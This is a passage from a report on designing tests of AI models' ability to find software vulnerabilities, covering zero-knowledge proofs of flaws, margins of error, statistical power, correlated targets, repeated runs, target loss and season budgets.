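1. The finder and the verifier agree on an exact version of the program and on what counts as a failure, such as writing outside reserved memory.
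2. The finder runs the program on a secret input and expresses every step of the run as equations.
3. The finder produces a proof that the equations hold and that the run ends in the agreed failure.
4. The verifier checks the proof without learning the input.

A valid proof would fill one gap in a commitment, because no one could produce it from an empty file or a false alarm. But it wouldn't show that the flaw was new or that a particular model had found it. Someone could take a crashing input from an old bug report and prove that it works.

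Zero-knowledge proofs also have practical drawbacks. Producing one takes vastly more computing than running the program, so they suit a small file that crashes a library much better than an attack that needs minutes of activity in an operating system. Logic bugs are harder still, because the two sides first have to define the failure precisely, for instance by writing out who may delete which project. Attackers also learn from the proof that this program has a flaw to find. The finder could hide the target by proving that a flaw exists in one of 50 named programs, but that would take even more computing.

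Cryptographic weaknesses can allow a simpler demonstration. If someone claims they can break a kind of encryption, a sceptic can encrypt a fresh message and ask for its contents. A correct answer is strong evidence of the ability and needn't reveal the method, though it does reveal which system is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI might not want to disclose even that much about their December findings. The test also wouldn't show whether an intelligence agency had known of the weakness for years.

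For most software flaws, confirmation from the maintainers takes less effort than a zero-knowledge proof and gives readers more information, including whether anyone has reported the flaw before. A proof is worth considering mainly when the flaw has to stay secret for a long time and the finder can't trust anyone else to examine it.

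## How many targets a test needs and what it costs

Even when a model has never seen the answers, its score depends partly on which targets the testers happened to choose. Adding targets reduces this effect, but each one costs money, so testers have to plan a test's size and budget together.

### The margin of error

Suppose that a model finds the flaw in 45 of 90 targets. The testers want to know how often it would succeed on similar software in general, and the 90 targets are only a sample of that software. For independent targets that a model either solves or doesn't, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the score as

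**√(p(1 − p) / n)**

where p is the success rate and n is the number of targets. Here it is 5.3 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 10 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many targets, or 360.

A model that finds nothing in 90 targets could still have a true success rate of about 3%, which matters to a developer who wants to relax the model's safeguards.

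### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models takes more targets because both scores are uncertain. Suppose that one model would find 40% of flaws and the other 20%, and the testers give each model its own group of targets. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real, and they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. They need about 80 targets in each group, and many more if the gap is smaller:

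| True success rates | Gap | Targets per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 20 points | About 80 |
| 40% and 30% | 10 points | About 350 |
| 40% and 35% | 5 points | About 1,500 |

A test comparing two models needs far fewer targets if both models search the same ones. Testers can use one set of 80 instead of two, which halves the total. The total can fall further because targets that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other. If the testers happen to choose an easy set, both scores rise and the gap between them changes little.

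For example, suppose that out of every 100 targets, both models find the flaw in 15, only the stronger model finds it in 25, only the weaker finds it in 5, and neither finds it in 55. The success rates are still 40% and 20%, but by Miller's method the testers need only about 51 targets in total, compared with 160 split between two separate groups.

Testing five models gives ten pairs to compare, which raises the chance that at least one pair will look different by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software package for planning and analysing such tests, can correct for this with Holm's method, which holds the strongest of the ten results to a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. At that threshold, the example needs about 87 targets instead of 51.

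A small test can also miss a real difference. Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym for leaked answers by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its cutoff. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, but with only 142 newer flaws, the drop was not statistically significant. If those were the true rates, a comparison of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time. The other three models did slightly better on the newer flaws, so the evidence for leakage is weak. However, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

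In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference in scores takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. CyberGym has 1,507 targets because OSS-Fuzz had already collected the flaws and the inputs that trigger them. A test on embargoed flaws is very unlikely to have that many targets, so its organisers should plan to detect only large differences and state in advance how large.

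### Several flaws from one project

These calculations assume that targets are independent, but flaws from one project often aren't. If a model copes well with the code of one network program, it will probably do well on all the flaws in that program. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple correction, called the design effect:

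**1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the number of flaws from each project, and ρ is the correlation between results within a project, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five flaws per project and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. Ninety targets then give as much information as 90 / 1.8 = 50 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 14.

The planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were more clustered than this. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven of its 24 projects had none, while Wireshark had 12 of the 63. If the correlation is again 0.2, the 63 flaws provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, after accounting for the unequal numbers per project. The five nearly identical flaws in shadowsocks probably had a correlation much closer to 1.

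The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and testers should measure the actual correlation from earlier results. Miller found that it varies a great deal between tests. In one reading test, with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, correcting for the correlation tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. In another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by just 10%.

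The best remedy is to take fewer flaws from each project. With two per project and the same correlation, 90 targets are worth 75.

### Repeated runs

A model can find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of variation with 60,000 runs on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words), running each one ten times on every task. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

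Scores on a smaller test would vary more. The standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' results is typically 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.5 points on 90. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points after a single run, but Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain on the 500 tasks takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36 (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026).

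Repeating runs reduces this randomness, but it doesn't make up for having too few targets. Miller works through a case in which the targets range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. With 90 such targets, the margins are:

| Runs per target | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 points |
| 2 | 8.4 points |
| 4 | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 6.5 points |
| Unlimited | 6.0 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. Counting ten runs on each of 90 targets as 900 independent results would give a margin of error of 3.3 points, about half the true one. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the design effect to repeats as well. In Miller's case, the correlation between runs on one target is a third, so the 900 runs are equivalent to 225 independent ones.

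### Success in at least one try

Testers sometimes count a target as solved if any of a model's runs succeeded. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in an average single run and 52.9% in at least one of five runs, but only 15.5% in all five. Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The single-run average is relevant to a company that scans its code once, while the share solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

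The share of challenges a model solves at least once means little without the number of attempts it had at each. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow security challenges at least once. If all the challenges were equally hard, that result would fit a per-attempt success rate of 91% with one attempt at each challenge, or 21% with ten.

AISI handles this well in its tests on simulated networks. It averages ten runs per model, limits each run to 100 million tokens, and labels any result that shows only the best attempt. In a vulnerability test, extra runs can also add work, because each one can produce another false alarm for someone to check.

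### Losing targets over a season

An embargoed target is lost if its flaw becomes public before the runs end. Nobody has measured a loss rate that testers could rely on, so the 10% a month used here is an assumption. At that rate, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the targets survive three months, and testers who want 80 usable targets have to start with about 110. (If losses occur continuously at a rate of 10% a month, the figures are 74% and 108.)

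| Monthly loss (assumed) | Surviving after three months | Starting targets for 80 usable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 94 |
| 10% | 73% | 110 |
| 20% | 51% | 157 |
| 30% | 34% | 234 |

Because these are averages, testers who start with 110 targets have only about an even chance of finishing with 80. They need to start with about 118 to be 90% sure of it.

Shortening the wait costs less than collecting spare targets. If testers run every model on each target within two weeks of receiving it, they lose only 5% of the targets at a loss rate of 10% a month, so 85 are enough. Disclosure deadlines of 30 days will soon make it impossible to hold many flaws for three months anyway.

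### What AI searches have cost

The cost of a search depends on the model, the size of the program and how long the model keeps trying. Published figures vary by a factor of several hundred:

| Search | Spending | What it paid for | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 2025 | About $3,000 | One attempt at each of 1,507 flaws | $2 per attempt |
| Anthropic on OpenBSD, 2026 | Under $20,000 | About 1,000 runs | Under $20 per run |
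| *Antiproof*, 2026 | $2,828 | A scan of 50 open-source projects | $57 per project |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | $359,000 | Seven systems on 53 tasks | About $970 per system and task |

CyberGym's $3,000 covers one model without extended reasoning. The whole study used more than $40,000 of hosted models and 1,000 hours on H100s, which are expensive AI chips. Wang and colleagues also offer a random subset of 300 flaws for testers with less money. Testing one model on it would cost about $600 at the same rate per flaw. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, the margin of error would grow from 2 to 4.5 percentage points, if the flaws are independent.

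Carlini and colleagues report that the thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total, and that the run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. They warn that the smaller figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

The money behind the larger figure also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500 before anyone checked it. Neither figure includes the researchers' time or searches of other programs that found nothing. A similar search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

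*Antiproof* (2026) reports reproducing the OpenBSD flaw for $0.46, but Anthropic had already described that flaw. The scan of 50 projects is more informative. It produced 17,574 candidates, of which the system accepted 510 as demonstrably exploitable, and 12 have received CVE numbers so far. That is $0.16 per candidate, about $5.50 per accepted finding, or $236 per CVE, though the last figure will fall if more CVE numbers follow. *Revelio* (2026), a system that looks for memory errors, found 19 zero-days for $300, about $16 each. These prices suggest that searching will not always be the main expense of a test.

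The AI Cyber Challenge's cost figures are harder to interpret. DARPA announced an average of about $152 "per competition task", while Carney's slides give the same figure as the cost per successful submission. At that price, $359,000 would buy about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. DARPA may have included duplicates. The average cost of $970 per system per task is more useful for planning a test.

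Only $82,000 of the $359,000 went to language models. The rest paid for cloud computers, which the systems used for work such as building programs and running fuzzers. A budget based only on a model's price per token would have left out more than three-quarters of the cost.

### What people cost

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, include checking in the cost of finding a flaw. They estimate the cost of checking by multiplying the number of candidate reports by the hours needed to check each one and the checker's hourly cost. A cheap search can therefore become expensive if it produces thousands of weak reports.

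Zhang and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how long expert checking takes. Their two patching agents produced 53 and 57 patches that passed every automatic test, and experts spent one person-week checking each set, or roughly 45 minutes per patch. At an assumed $100 an hour, checking cost about $4,000 per set, while the model usage that produced the patches cost $120 for one agent and $222 for the other. The checking was worthwhile because 38% of one set and 46% of the other were wrong.

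A vulnerability report can take longer to check than a patch. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that experts need about five hours, or $500 at the same assumed wage, to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. A report with a working proof of concept should take much less time to check.

Preparing a target also takes skilled work. To add one flaw to BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues (a different team) had to install the software with its servers and databases, turn the written report into a working demonstration, and verify or write a patch. They then added checks to confirm that the program still worked and reviewed one another's code. They call this highly labour-intensive but don't say how many hours it took.

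Bug bounties give some idea of what a finder might want for an unpublished flaw. The 40 bounties in BountyBench ranged from $10 to $30,485. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes 39 zero-days in Windows that earned $203,000, an average of about $5,200 each. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) reports $20,000 for one exploitable flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Brokers who buy attacks for governments pay far more. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 price list with offers of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. But brokers pay for a reliable attack and the exclusive right to use it, and testers need neither. Someone who lets testers use a flaw for two weeks can still report it and collect the bounty, so a fee of a few hundred dollars and public credit might be enough.

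### A budget for one season

The cost of a season is the sum of four parts:

**targets × (acquisition + set-up)**
**+ models × targets × runs × cost per run**
**+ reports × checking cost**
**+ fixed staff**

The example below has 100 targets, five models and ten runs of each model on each target. The other inputs are assumptions. Each run costs $50, more than Anthropic's OpenBSD average, to allow for long searches and cloud computers. Each target costs $500 to acquire and takes 15 hours to set up, at $100 an hour. After software removes duplicates and failed demonstrations, two reports per model remain for each target, and a person spends an hour checking each report. Three staff work for six months at a cost of $150,000 a year each.

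| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 × $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Computing | 5 × 100 × 10 × $50 | $250,000 |
| Checking | 1,000 × $100 | $100,000 |
| Staff | 3 × $75,000 | $225,000 |
| Total | | $775,000 |

Computing is the largest cost, but it is less than a third of the total. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
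| Cost per run ($50) | $2 | $535,000 | $350 | $2,275,000 |
| Targets (100) | 50 | $500,000 | 200 | $1,325,000 |
| Cost per target ($2,000) | $500 | $625,000 | $6,700 | $1,245,000 |
| Checking time per report (1 hour) | 45 minutes | $750,000 | 5 hours | $1,175,000 |
| Models (5) | 2 | $565,000 | 10 | $1,125,000 |
| Runs (10) | 4 | $625,000 | 20 | $1,025,000 |
| Staff (3) | 1 | $625,000 | 6 | $1,000,000 |

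The cost per run matters most because it is so uncertain. At CyberGym's $2 per run, computing is 2% of the total and nearly all the money goes to people. At $350, the price of Xint's 25-hour search in May, computing is 77%. Testers can limit this risk by capping the cost of each run, as long as they publish the cap with the score.

Checking could cost more than everything else if the automatic filtering fails. If each of the 5,000 runs produced a separate report that took five hours to check, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person, and cost $2.5 million.

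If the testers prepare every target at the start and lose 10% of the remaining targets each month for three months, they have to pay for 137 to end up with 100, which adds $74,000 to the cost.

Under Miller's formula and his assumptions about difficulty and agreement between models, this season could reliably detect a gap of about 11 points between two models, or 14 points after correcting for ten comparisons. Ten runs per target is probably not the best use of the money. With four runs per target, the testers could afford 137 targets for almost the same total. The margin of error on a single model's score would fall from 6.2 points to 5.9, and the larger set would cover more kinds of software.

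The budget leaves out the maintainers' work. If the models find 100 new flaws and each takes a maintainer four hours to assess and fix, the test creates 400 hours of work for people who may be volunteers. A fair budget would include another $40,000 to pay them at the same hourly rate.

### The four kinds of target compared

A target's cost depends on where its flaw comes from. The dollar figures in this table are rough estimates based on the same assumptions as the budget.

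| Kind of target | Main cost | Leakage risk | Realism | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed after the cutoff | Set-up, about $1,500 | Moderate: early traces and uncertain cutoffs | High | Until a model trains on later data |
| Embargoed | Set-up, a fee and negotiation, from $2,000 to $7,000 | Low, if nobody leaks the flaw | High | Days or weeks |
| Planted | Expert writing and set-up, perhaps $3,000 | Low while private, though models may recognise changes or patterns | Low to moderate | Months or years, if providers keep no copies |
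| Current software, no answer key | Checking reports, $75 to $500 each | Very low for the flaw itself, higher for copies of old mistakes | Highest | Until maintainers fix what the models find |

Testers can spread the cost of a planted flaw over several seasons. A $3,000 flaw that lasts four seasons costs $750 a season, less than half as much as an embargoed target, which can be used only once. Current software costs almost nothing to acquire, but testers can't use it to measure a success rate. Testers with a limited budget could use planted flaws for most targets and a smaller set of embargoed targets to check the ranking.

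### Who might pay

Governments are the most likely funders, because they want the results and have paid for similar work. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the AI Cyber Challenge's final. The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million for putting the systems to use. The total is $23.9 million, more than 60 times what the finalists spent on computing in the final. That money rewarded teams for building new systems. A test of models that companies already sell needs no prizes, so it should cost closer to the roughly $1.3 million in grants for a two-year round of CASP.

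AI developers could donate the computing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the AI Cyber Challenge's final. Free access to the models would cut the example budget by up to $250,000, but it would make testers depend on the companies they were judging. An agreement to provide the credits before the season, whatever the results, would reduce that problem.

Large software companies also have a reason to contribute. Pesoli and colleagues report that Google paid more than $17 million in bug bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. The whole example season would cost less than 5% of that. A company whose products were among the targets would learn which tools find flaws in its code, and might receive reports of new flaws. But it shouldn't choose the targets, because it could leave out the products it expected to produce the most embarrassing results.
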